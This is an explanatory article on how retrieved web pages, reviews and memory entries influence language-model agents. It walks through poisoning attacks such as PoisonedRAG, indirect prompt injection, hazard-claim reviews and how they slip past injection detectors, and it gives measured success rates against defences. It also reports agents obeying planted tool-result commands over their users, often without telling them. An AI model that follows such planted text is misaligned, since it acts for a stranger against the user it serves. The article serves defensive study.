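# How retrieved documents influence the behaviour of language-model agents

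## How a retrieved document reaches an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. A language-model agent is a larger system built around such a model. It keeps track of a task over many steps, makes plans, and acts through tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter, a file system, and sometimes a payment service. Chu (2026) defines agents similarly in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and counts memory among their standard parts.

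A retrieved document is any text that an agent fetches while it works and that neither its developer nor its user wrote, such as a web page, product review, file, search result or note from an earlier job. Agents need these documents because a model's training stops at some date and leaves gaps even before then, and developers can't retrain a large model every time a shop changes its opening hours. This means a stranger who writes a web page can affect what the agent tells its user or does on the user's behalf.

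The simplest arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system selects passages from an outside collection and shows them to the model, which uses them to answer a question. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that have appeared above its search results since 2024, work this way. Such answers reach a very large audience. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, said in a clip aired in On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* that more than one billion people use AI Mode, the company's chatbot-style search, each month.

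### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks which technology journalists can eat the most hot dogs. The system first needs a search query. Plain RAG uses the user's question as the query, while an agent usually writes its own and may write several, revising them based on the first search's results.

The query goes to the retriever, the component that selects which documents the model sees. Sometimes this is an ordinary web search engine. In many systems it uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The operator cuts the collection into short passages in advance, and an encoder (a smaller neural network) turns each passage into an embedding. When a query arrives, an encoder turns it into an embedding too, and the retriever scores every passage by how closely its embedding matches the query's. A common score is the dot product, which is calculated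 by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but in an invented example with two, a query at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.75 against a passage at (0.8, 0.3) and 0.18 against one at (0.1, 0.9).

The retriever then keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores, which is called top-*k* selection. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set *k* to five with a collection of about 2.7 million passages. Passages outside those five had no effect on the answer, however accurate they were.

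Next the system assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. The context holds the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer or operator), the user's message, the selected passages, and any text left from earlier steps. Markers usually separate these parts, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. But the model still receives the whole context as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), so text from a stranger's blog arrives in the same sequence as the developer's instructions. Chu adds that agent software typically puts tool output back into the context without explicitly marking how far to trust it.

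The model uses this context to generate an answer or, in an agent, a tool call, such as opening a link, running code or sending an email. The result of the call goes into the context and the model generates again, so one task can involve dozens of retrievals, each shaped by the last. Some agents also save notes, which they can retrieve as documents later. Chu describes how a page read during a routine search could corrupt an agent's stored memory in this way and alter its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session.

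Reading a retrieved page does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. The page stops influencing the agent once it leaves the context, unless a copy remains in the agent's memory or a developer later trains the model on it. An attacker can therefore steer the result without touching either the model or the user's prompt, as *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. The survey traces the route from outside source to delivered answer through six stages.

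### The hot-dog championship

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent about twenty minutes writing a page for his personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist, and filled the other places with invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to take part. Within a day Google's Gemini, its AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked, though Anthropic's Claude did not. Landymore reports in *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* that the chatbots sometimes added that the page might be a joke, until Germain edited it to state that it was not satire.

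The speed of the effect suggests that the blog post reached the tools through web search rather than training, since developers do not retrain and release a model overnight because of one new post. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* made it sound like training when it described the companies as scraping the web and feeding it into their models without vetting. Landymore explains that the tools search the web for answers that their training data lacks. In this case, neither the training data nor the rest of the web had anything on the subject. Gizmodo noted that Google's figures for searches on the topic form a flat line, so a single page could be the only source.

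Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it, as he recounted in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Reports differ on whether the trick kept working. The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026), a digest of the BBC story, reported that it still worked on AI Overviews on 24 February. When Gizmodo ran the search, Google's summary named no journalist and stated that no prominent ones were known for competitive eating. ChatGPT first gave a list of hypothetical champions and, when pressed for real information, mentioned Germain's claim but described it as not real reporting. Gizmodo's account is better evidence because its reporter queried the systems directly, but such answers can change from one day to the next, so both accounts may have been right at the time.

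It is less clear that anyone had fixed the underlying weakness. By then the web also held news coverage exposing the hoax, and Google's summary, after some prodding, mentioned a case of AI systems being tricked about a hot-dog-eating reporter. The retriever may just have had better documents to choose from. A second page that Germain invented also suggests that the weakness remained. It ranked traffic police by their hula-hooping skill, and when the host of the Scientific American podcast searched for the topic during the recording, AI Overviews presented the fictitious officers as real. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival hot-dog page that ranked her first, but it failed. Germain guessed that several other pages supported his own by then, including his BBC article, which repeated the claim to debunk it.

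On 15 May 2026 Google reworded its spam policies, which now count "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or not appear in results. The earlier version of the sentence did not mention AI, as Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* reported. *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports Google's position that the new text only clarifies rules it already enforced. Search Engine Journal noted that Google had not said how it would enforce the rule on generated answers.

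### Two conditions

Claude didn't mention the championship. Its search may never have returned the page, or the model may have read the page and discounted it. Someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which. PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in February 2024, is based on this distinction. They reasoned that a planted text must score high enough to enter the top *k* results (the retrieval condition) and must make the model give the attacker's answer once the text is in its context (the generation condition).

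The attack handles getting a passage retrieved and getting the model to give a false answer separately. For a question such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and a false answer such as "Tim Cook", the attacker asks GPT-4 to write a passage of about thirty words that would lead a reader to the false answer. The attacker then gives a model only that passage as context, and has GPT-4 write another if the model doesn't give the false answer. One to three attempts were enough on average. To get the passage retrieved, the attacker puts the question in front of it, because the retriever looks for text similar to the question. This version of the attack needs no access to the retriever.

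Zou and colleagues tested the result on 100 factual questions from each of three public datasets, planting five texts per question. On Natural Questions, a set of queries answerable from Wikipedia, the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the system gives the attacker's answer) was 97% with Google's PaLM 2, the default model. They also planted texts that satisfied only one condition:

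| Planted text (Natural Questions, five copies or variants) | Share of the top five it filled | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone, with no claim | 100% | 3% |
| A random-looking string tuned to the retriever | 99% | 1% |
| A string tuned to force the answer from the model | 0% | 2% |
| The false passage without the question | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

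The first three rows show most clearly that each condition is necessary. The fourth is more relevant to ordinary life, because a false passage with no trick attached is just misinformation, and it succeeded more often than not. On HotpotQA, another of the datasets, such passages filled 99% of the top five places and succeeded every time. Someone who writes plainly about a subject that few others cover may meet the retrieval condition without trying, as Germain did.

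These figures are dated, partly because the models are from 2023. The attacker also planted five texts for five places, so nearly everything the model read was the attacker's material. The headline result is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves when it has to weigh a false passage against true ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later introduced CorruptRAG, a variant that limits the attacker to one text per question and still manipulates the output. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, repeated the five-text attack on GPT-3.5-turbo with fifty retrieved passages and measured success rates of 64% to 87% across the three datasets. Adding a filter between the retriever and the model cut those rates to between 3% and 14%.

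The two conditions combine by multiplication. Take an invented case: a shoe company publishes a page praising its own running shoe. If the retriever selects the page for 40 of every 100 relevant questions, and the model recommends the shoe in half of those 40, the page is present for 20 recommendations:

hit rate × success once retrieved = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

Doubling either factor doubles the product, and if either factor is zero, so is the product. The company could therefore spend its money on search ranking or on more convincing copy, and a defender can target either factor. Google's spam penalties, for instance, affect only the first factor.

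This calculation needs a correction when the model might have produced the outcome anyway. If the model would recommend the same shoe in 10 of 100 conversations without seeing the page, the total rate is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. Subtracting the baseline of 0.10 leaves 16 recommendations per 100 that are due to the page. The correction can matter a good deal for a popular product, but it hardly matters for a bizarre falsehood, because the baseline is close to zero. Published experiments that put the document straight into the context measure only the second factor, which is how often the outcome occurs once the model has the document. The rate in actual use will be lower whenever the retriever sometimes fails to return the document.

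### What changes, and who wrote the document

"Success" in these experiments meant a wrong factual answer, which is the easiest effect to score because it can be checked against the right one. Recommendations are harder to score, since several products may be defensible and the document only has to move one of them up the list. Landymore repeats a method that the search consultant Harpreet Chatha described to the BBC, in which a company publishes a page on the year's best waterproof shoes and ranks its own brand first, above its competitors. Germain, speaking to Scientific American, cited a study in which roughly 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best of" questions drew on a company blog that ranked the company first.

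A document can also shift the stance a model expresses on a disputed question with no agreed correct answer. Xu and colleagues list attacks built for this purpose, such as FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG. Documents can also change an agent's actions. The same survey describes AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, which plant records in an agent's memory to affect its later planning or behaviour. Actions deserve separate treatment because a person can still doubt a bad answer, whereas an agent may send money before anyone reviews the decision.

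All the documents discussed so far influenced agents by making claims. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) first described a different technique, indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in outside content and the agent obeys it, although that person has no authority over the agent. The paper demonstrated the technique on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems, and showed that web page text invisible to the user could take control of the model's behaviour, including whether and how an application called its other tools.

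The people behind influential documents vary as much as the documents' effects. Some made a mistake or were not writing for a machine. In 2024, AI Overviews advised people to add glue to pizza, a recommendation Fortune (2024) called persistent. According to Germain, the early system pulled in material from all over the web that was sometimes completely wrong.

Commercial promotion is more deliberate. Gizmodo relays examples from Germain, including AI answers that falsely described a brand of cannabis gummies as free from side effects, and results about Turkish hair-transplant clinics and gold retirement accounts that came straight from press releases. People manipulated search results before chatbots existed. Fortune reports that in 2005 pranksters made a search for "miserable failure" return George W. Bush's official biography. Searchers then saw whose page it was, but people who read a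 generated summary often never open the source.

Hostile planting produces what security researchers call a poisoned document, which is written or altered so that agents that retrieve it produce an outcome its author wants. The attacker might post fake news, set up a website, edit a page that anyone can change, or, as an insider, add a file to a company's private collection. Promotion can also fit this definition, as when a shoe seller publishes a page ranking its own shoes. Such a page differs from an attack mostly in how false it is and how much harm it causes.

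The last origin is the selection of documents, which can slant an answer even when every document is sincere and accurate. For example, a user might ask an agent why a new vaccine schedule is a mistake. The retriever matches the wording of the question and returns five accurate articles by critics of the schedule. Equally accurate articles in its favour rank sixth to tenth and do not reach the model, so the answer may lean heavily against the schedule. Penalising authors or filtering out false claims would not correct this slant.

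## The view that documents should inform an agent but never instruct it

In indirect prompt injection, an agent obeys a command that a stranger has hidden in the text it retrieves, and many AI developers see this obedience as the fault to fix. They accept that agents must read pages by strangers, some of them hostile, so they try to teach the model that retrieved text can supply information for its existing task but cannot give it a new one. Similarly, an accountant who receives a letter that reads "pay £5,000 into this account today" learns that the sender wants money, but leaves the decision to pay to the employer.

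Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI gave the idea its usual form in 2024, under the name "instruction hierarchy". *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) summarises it as the principle that models should rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. Most retrieved documents reach an agent as tool outputs, so they rank lowest.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, states that tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text "have no authority by default". The model must treat any instructions inside them as information. In one example, a developer uses the model to sort blog comments into spam and not spam. One comment promotes a cryptocurrency and adds a note telling language models that the comment is definitely not spam, but the correct label is still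 spam. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records an update on 29 October 2026 that reorganised the *Model Spec* around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent.

Anthropic takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. Askell and Carlsmith, its main writers, use "principals" for the people whose instructions Claude should give weight to, such as operators and users. Documents, search results and tool results are not principals, and Claude should treat instructions in them as "information rather than as commands that must be heeded". If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note them and then act on what the user wants.

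In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to companies that hide directions to shopping and planning agents in material about their own products. They argue that permission to publish such material "does not imply authority to direct the user's agent". With GPT-5 as the agent, hidden directions raised the share of simulated users who approved the company's product by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points, depending on the test environment.

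The view is attractive because one rule would cover every attack that hides commands in a document. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model might resist a hidden command to send away a password file. It might recognise that such requests are a common attack, which helps only with attacks that resemble those in its training. Or it might recognise that the text came from a web page and therefore has no authority to give commands, which would work however the attacker phrased the request. A model that relied on the source of the text would not need to detect malice or judge whether the page was true. It could also still send files when its user asked, whereas a model that had only learned to distrust such requests might refuse.

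In practice the rule has exceptions, because people often want an agent to follow a document. A programmer who asks a coding agent to add a feature expects it to follow the project's README file. OpenAI handles this through delegation, in which a user or developer gives a source some authority, sometimes implicitly. The model should then follow instructions that are clearly intended and low in risk, ignore those unrelated to the task, and ask before doing anything with serious side effects. It still has to judge the instructions themselves. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the agent to follow the security updates on the company's internal wiki, but an intruder has edited the page so that it now says to turn off two-factor authentication. A model that relied only on the source of the text would comply, because the user did delegate authority to that page.

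### System prompts and retrieved documents compared

System prompts and retrieved documents can contain identical sentences. They differ in almost everything around the sentences:

| | System prompt | Retrieved document |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The developer or operator | Anyone who can publish a page, post a review, send an email or edit a file |
| When it arrives | Before the user's first message | Partway through the task, after a search or other tool call |
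| How software marks it | With a system or developer tag | With a tool tag, or as quoted text inside another message |
| What training attaches to the mark | Follow this unless a higher rule forbids it | Use this as information and ignore its commands, unless someone with authority has delegated |
| How long it lasts | Throughout the conversation, and again in the next one | From its arrival until it leaves the context, or longer if the agent saves it |
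| Who can inspect it | The operator, but usually not the user | Anyone with access to the source, though often nobody looks |

Anthropic also requires operators to accept its usage policies, which makes them responsible for how their products use Claude. A web page's author has made no such agreement and may not know that the agent exists. An operator can also test a system prompt for weeks before release, whereas a retrieved page may have been written a minute before the agent opens it.

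Even a document that stays in an agent's context only briefly can influence many decisions, so a hostile one is more dangerous when the agent reads it early in a long task. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, measured this on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which some tool results contain planted commands. Among tasks that took an undefended agent four rounds of tool use, commands that arrived in the first round succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 15% in the second, 6% in the third and zero in the fourth. The researchers attribute this to the model reading the command again before each later decision. The kinds of task may also have differed between the groups, so the size of the decline is less certain than its direction.

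### A boundary that models learn

An operating system can stop a program from changing a file, whatever the program contains, but a language model has no such check on how a document affects its output. The role tags that separate the parts of its context are also tokens. The application's software controls these tags, so the author of a web page can't normally insert a real one. But a tag affects the model only because developers trained it on examples to treat the text after that tag in a certain way. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition of its Model Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the specification.

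Even the system prompt's influence varies. Usama and Chang (2026) compared the internal activations (the numbers that each layer computes) of 17 open models with and without system prompts in *The System Prompt Illusion*. Prompts that assigned a persona noticeably changed about 50% of the layers, averaged over the fourteen smaller models. Safety prompts changed about 7%, hardly more than near-empty prompts did. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply. That may be too strong, because their 100 test questions covered general matters such as factual recall and creative writing, where an instruction to refuse dangerous requests has little relevance. The finding that the effect varies by type of instruction is better supported, and the system tag alone probably does not confer authority.

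### Who the model registers as speaking

A model that obeys a command in a web page may have represented the text as tool output and obeyed it anyway, or it may have represented the text as coming from the user. The model's answer alone doesn't show which happened. Ye and colleagues studied the models with probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations and predict some property of the text it is processing.

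To build the probes, the researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained a classifier to identify the tag. Since the passages did not vary, the classifier could learn only the trace that the tag left in the activations. The researchers then replaced the tags around users' messages with tool tags in 200 real conversations, and ran these through four open-weight models of about 20 to 120 billion parameters. The probes still assigned 76% to 88% probability to "user" and never more than 20% to "tool", although they should have switched to "tool" if the models tracked tags. In these models, text that sounded like a user left nearly the same internal trace as text with a user's tag.

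This confusion also predicted whether the agent would follow a planted command. Ye and colleagues put the same command, to send out a private file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied the wording around it. Across 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest probe scores for user text and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

A correlation like this could arise if the more user-like wordings were also more persuasive for some other reason. Another experiment tests that possibility more directly, though for a different role. The researchers planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning, then had another model rewrite it to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%, so most of the effect evidently came from the style.

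The probes covered only four models, all with open weights, and they rely on the assumption that a model represents roles in a fairly simple geometric form. Within those limits, the result raises a problem for the instruction hierarchy, because a model can't give a web page the low priority it should have if it is, in effect, treating the page as text from its user.

### Order, role and label

A system prompt comes earlier than a tool result, has a different tag, and often opens with a phrase such as "Operator policy". When a model follows one over the other, any of these differences could be the reason. Laddha and colleagues separated them by keeping the text of each instruction fixed and changing only how it was delivered.

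The WhoWins benchmark has 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five conflicting instructions. In one, the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specify a different style of capitals and separators for the names in a data file. The conflicts are harmless, and ordinary code scores each reply by checking which instruction it followed. The researchers tested 14 open-weight models from three families, most of them both with and without a reasoning step. These 26 configurations produced nearly 1.9 million scored replies.

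The families behaved very differently:

| Model family | How often the operator's line, sent first, beat a later line | How often the later of two other lines won |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6–17% | 69–89% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12–42% | 60–81% |
| gpt-oss | 63–76% | 51–58% |

These figures exclude replies that followed none of the instructions. The "other lines" came from the user, a tool result or a saved note, and the researchers tested both orders.

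In Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, whether an instruction came last affected behaviour far more than whether it came from the operator. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to rank system, developer and user messages, and they mostly followed the operator. This pattern is consistent with the boundary being learned, but the two families also differ in chat format, and gpt-oss has only two members. The gpt-oss models also failed to act fairly often. When Laddha and colleagues included those replies, the share that followed the operator fell from 76% to 51% for the larger model and from 63% to 35% for the smaller.

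Message boundaries also changed the result. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the model followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, that dropped to between 23% and 63%.

Oddly, in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the operator's line prevailed less often when it was in the real system message than when the same labelled text came first in a user message. The drop appeared in all 26 configurations and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. In those tasks, the software also places descriptions of the available tools in the system message, next to the operator's line. The experiment can't separate the effect of these descriptions from that of the system tag, so it doesn't show that system tags weaken instructions in general. The drop did not appear in formatting tasks, which have no tool descriptions.

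For retrieved documents, the most relevant conflict is between the user and a tool result. The hierarchy is clear that the user should always win. The larger gpt-oss model followed the user's instruction in 69% of these conflicts, and Qwen3-14B without reasoning did so in only 53%. The tool read a configuration file, which an agent might reasonably follow if nobody objected, so a random web page might override the user less often. The user would rarely find out about the conflict, since at most 3% of replies in two-way conflicts mentioned or hinted at one.

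Anyone can type a label such as "Instruction:", unlike a role tag. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) tested how much a label alone affects a model's answers. Before each of 500 multiple-choice questions, they put a sentence asserting that a particular wrong option was correct, and varied only the label in front of that sentence. GPT-5.5 answered 85% of the questions correctly without the false sentence. With the sentence added, it gave the planted answer 95.6% of the time when the label was "Instruction:", 72.4% when there was no label, and 11.4% when the label was "Example:".

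Three other models showed the same contrast between "Instruction:" and "Example:", with gaps of 53 to 73 points. On Llama-3-8B, the invented word "Zorple:" produced 88% adoption, slightly more than "Instruction:" did, so not every label worked through its meaning. The labels' effect nearly vanished on arithmetic problems, where a model has to work out the answer and can't take one from the list.

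Developers who write templates for retrieved text routinely choose labels like these, often just for tidiness. Labelling every document as an example to protect an agent would presumably make the model disregard true statements as well as false ones, so the documents could no longer inform it.

### Training models to ignore embedded commands

If models learn the boundary between instructions and data, developers can try to teach it better. StruQ, published in 2024, puts the user's instruction and the outside data in separate slots of a fixed format. According to Wen and colleagues, training then uses examples to teach the model to follow the instruction slot and ignore commands in the data slot. For instance, a user might want a summary of a hotel review that ends with an order to print the word "hacked". The training example would pair this input with an ordinary summary.

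SecAlign (2025) adds preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. In the hotel example, the developer would supply both the summary and the word "hacked", and train the model to make the summary more likely relative to "hacked". Meta-SecAlign is a later version of the same approach.

Developers can also mark untrusted text, with or without this training. A method called Spotlighting surrounds the text with delimiters or encodes it, so that it looks different from the user's words. OpenAI advises developers to put such text in a dedicated "untrusted text" block where one is available, and otherwise in a structured format such as JSON. Some formats require software to rewrite special characters inside the text, which makes it harder for an attacker to close the block early and continue as though outside it. Marking helps the model tell where a document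 begins and ends, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will use this information. The tool tags in Ye and colleagues' experiment were marks of this kind.

Defences trained on a fixed set of attacks may learn what those attacks look like and little else. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 of AgentDojo's attacks so that each harmful request blended into a plausible task and took effect several steps later. They kept the attacker's goal, the target tool and the location of the planted text the same. The attacks' success rate rose from 6% to 21% against Meta-SecAlign, and from 8% to 54% against TSGuard, a separate model that checks an agent's steps.

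Their own defence, CoDeL, trains the model against attacks that change as the model improves. In each round, an automated attacker searches for planted text that still works on the current model, favouring attacks that the model is slow to detect. The developers then train the model on those failures. The scoring discourages the model from avoiding attacks by abandoning the user's task. At each step, the model gains 2 points for refusing the planted command and loses 8 if the attack succeeds. It separately gains 1.2 for advancing the task and loses 2.5 for wasting the step.

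On AgentDojo, with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, CoDeL cut the attack success rate from 36% to 4%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed rose from 63% to 78%. Meta-SecAlign held the attack success rate to 7% on the same model but completed only 46% of the tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, Meta-SecAlign let fewer attacks succeed than CoDeL (2.5% versus 5.1%) but again completed far fewer tasks.

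### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark with a fixed list of attacks measures how well a defence stops attackers who don't adapt to it. Real attackers can revise attacks that fail. Nasr and colleagues argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that researchers should test defences against people and programs that do this. Ye and colleagues, citing that work among others, report that such attackers routinely approached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

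Ye and colleagues see this as a sign that models have memorised attacks but still do not identify who is speaking. They argue that developers who patch each new attack will never finish, and that the patches have a drawback. A model that treats every request to upload a file as suspect will also be less likely to carry out its own user's requests. Its actions then depend on what it judges to be safe rather than on what the person with authority asked for.

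Developers of trained defences have responded by using adaptive attackers in training and testing. Yang and colleagues tested CoDeL, without further training, against two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence. On AutoDojo, 8% of attacks succeeded against CoDeL, compared with 19% against Meta-SecAlign. On ASPI, the figures were 12% and 17%. When a version of CoDeL was trained only on AgentDojo's original attacks, nearly 10% of attacks succeeded on the standard test, compared with 4% for the regular version, which suggests that training against adaptive attacks helped.

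This is progress, but it doesn't settle the argument. Both adaptive sets reuse AgentDojo's tasks, which CoDeL trained on, and the models were small. An 8% attack success rate is also high for an agent with access to a bank account. At that rate, an attacker who plants text where 1,000 such agents will read it could expect about 80 successes. That is one reason some engineers prefer limits enforced outside the model, which still hold when the model follows the wrong text.

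It is also unclear whether CoDeL's model has learned to separate the user's goal from the attacker's in general, or has just learned many more attack patterns. Success rates on familiar tasks can't distinguish the two. Ye and colleagues suggest using their probes on trained defences to see whether the internal confusion of roles has gone, which would be a more direct test.

### Obedience and belief

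A model that never obeyed a document could still be misled by one. Thomas Germain's hot-dog page contained no instructions, and the chatbots used it as a source of information, as they should under the instruction hierarchy.

One of the labels in the labelling experiment by Zhu and colleagues was "Reference:", which marks the sentence after it as a source, not an instruction. Under that label, GPT-5.5 gave the planted wrong answer 80% of the time, although it could answer most of the questions correctly on its own. A developer who followed the hierarchy and marked every retrieved passage as reference material would not have prevented this.

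A command can also differ very little from a claim. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has shared an income figure and a social security number asks about a tax credit. The agent finds a page recommending that readers check their eligibility at a web address that includes both details. OpenAI treats visiting the address as blindly following embedded instructions. The page's author could just as easily have written that the tax authority's official checker is at that address. That sentence gives no order, but an agent that believed it might still send the number there to help its user.

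OpenAI asks its models to consider whether a destination is trustworthy before sending data there, and Anthropic asks Claude to be sceptical of unreliable websites. Both companies are asking their models to weigh evidence, but a ranking of who may give orders provides no method for doing so.

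## The view that persuasive evidence matters more than hidden commands

Some security researchers worry less about hidden commands than about a convincing fake review that leads an agent to book a bad hotel. In this technique, called declarative influence, someone steers an agent with statements presented as facts or opinions rather than with commands. The agent helps the attacker while working on the task its user set.

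People who hold this view argue that most defences look for commands and so miss misleading evidence. A false review may contain no commands, so a detector that scans for them won't flag it, and training a model to ignore commands in tool results won't help. Benchmarks made up of planted commands can't reveal this weakness either. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the trickery that con artists use on people. Software that screens incoming text then has to do something as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, researchers at Google DeepMind distinguish hidden commands from "semantic manipulation", in which emotional or authoritative wording distorts an agent's conclusions.

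### Fabricated hazards in ordinary reviews

In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) compared claims with commands on the same pages. For each of ten travel services, such as diving centres, taxi drivers and wineries, they assembled a page of reviews and listings and wrote 50 requests for a recommendation. A quarter of the reviews on each page came from the attacker and promoted a fictitious business called LocalGems. An attack succeeded if the agent named LocalGems as its main or only recommendation. The researchers put the page straight into the agent's context, so the main results cover only what happens after retrieval.

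The planted reviews made three kinds of claim. Safety reviews reported an invented hazard at the established businesses, such as a lapsed certification, and presented it as a deliberate choice that the business had then covered up. Authority reviews cited an official body's endorsement of LocalGems. Attribute reviews compared the businesses on concrete qualities and favoured LocalGems. Some reviews urged readers to choose LocalGems, as real reviewers often do, but they addressed other travellers and never the model.

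The safety reviews succeeded in 60.4% of queries, and commands in the same position succeeded in 66.0%. Two controls show that the agents did not simply follow whatever the planted reviews favoured. Reviews that complained of unethical conduct but mentioned no hazard succeeded in 8.2% of queries, and reviews that only praised LocalGems succeeded in 6.8%. With no planted text, agents chose it 0.7% of the time. Zendel and colleagues compared the safety reviews with commands and misconduct complaints on four of their six models, but tested plain praise on three, so the small gap between the two controls means little. The gap between safety reviews and misconduct complaints is much better supported, because it appeared in all ten services and on all four models, ranging from 23 to 84 percentage points by model.

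The researchers then ran the planted texts through two detectors that companies use to screen for prompt injection. They multiplied each text's success rate by the share of texts that the detector passed:

| Detector | Hazards passed | Commands passed | Estimated success, hazards | Estimated success, commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | all | 60.4% | 66.0% |
| ProtectAI | 100% | 54% | 60.4% | 35.7% |
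| Lakera Guard | 78% | 16% | 47.1% | 10.6% |

By this estimate, hazards were 1.7 times as effective as commands with one detector in place and 4.4 times as effective with the other. Lakera Guard also flagged 8% of the genuine reviews, so some of the hazards it caught may have been false alarms too. Both detectors let through all the misconduct complaints, but those rarely worked.

The multiplication probably exaggerates the advantage. It treats the attack as one item that either passes or fails, but the attacker posts many reviews and the detector screens each separately. If the detector removes most of the commands on a page, the few that remain may be enough. In another test by Zendel and colleagues, four safety reviews on a page of 120 succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 78% for 32 reviews. They didn't repeat that test with commands, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown.

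### Eliminating rivals or ranking the target first

An agent can choose LocalGems by ruling out other businesses or by ranking it above them without ruling any out. Safety reviews worked mostly by elimination. The agent ruled out a legitimate business in 97% to 99% of their successes on four of the six models, and in 70% to 75% on the other two. The share was at most 64% for authority reviews and at most 28% for attribute reviews. Another language model assigned these labels. In a sample of answers, its labels matched a human checker's 90% of the time on whether an attack had succeeded, but agreement was only moderate on how the agent had reached its choice, so the split is less reliable than the success rates.

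Zendel and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits the caution that safety training instils. Results for the individual models support this only in part:

| Model | Attribute | Authority | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3% | 4.0% | 22.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.6% | 68.1% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.5% | 75.3% | 74.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 85.5% | 76.3% | 74.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.9% | 78.9% | 83.7% |
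| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 73.5% | 90.7% | 86.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the explanation well. It resisted official endorsements and favourable comparisons but was still fairly susceptible to claims about hazards. But ordinary comparisons worked best on four of the other models. A specific reason to prefer LocalGems, which the plain praise in the control reviews lacked, was enough to sway those models without a safety warning. The evidence therefore supports the broader claim, that agents act on specific and relevant statements by strangers, more than it supports the claim about safety training.

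Averages also hide large differences between services. In a later test with jeep tours, taxi drivers and historical tours, safety reviews succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 52.7% of queries before the researchers added any defence.

### Browsers and retrievers

To test finished products, Zendel and colleagues put a poisoned page on a website they controlled and asked four browser agents for a recommendation, 20 times for each attack. Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose the attacker's listing every time after reading the hazard reviews and 20% of the time after reading commands. After reading the hazard reviews, Perplexity's Comet chose it 60% of the time and OpenAI's Codex browser 20% of the time, but neither ever chose it after reading commands. Brave's assistant chose it every time under both attacks. All the trials used one page, but they show that the effect occurs in finished products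 as well as in bare models with a researcher's prompt.

A browser reads whatever page its user has open. When a retriever selects the pages, the attacker also has to meet the retrieval condition. The researchers tested this with taxi drivers and jeep tours, using collections of nine or ten pages, two of which contained planted reviews:

| Retriever and pages selected | Queries that retrieved a poisoned page | Success once retrieved | Success overall |
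|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, one page | 59% | 61.8% | 30% |
| BM25, three pages | 89% | 66.0% | 57% |
| BM25, five pages | 98% | 51.4% | 50% |
| Embeddings, one page | 1% | too few to measure | 1% |
| Embeddings, three pages | 5% | 20.0% | 1% |
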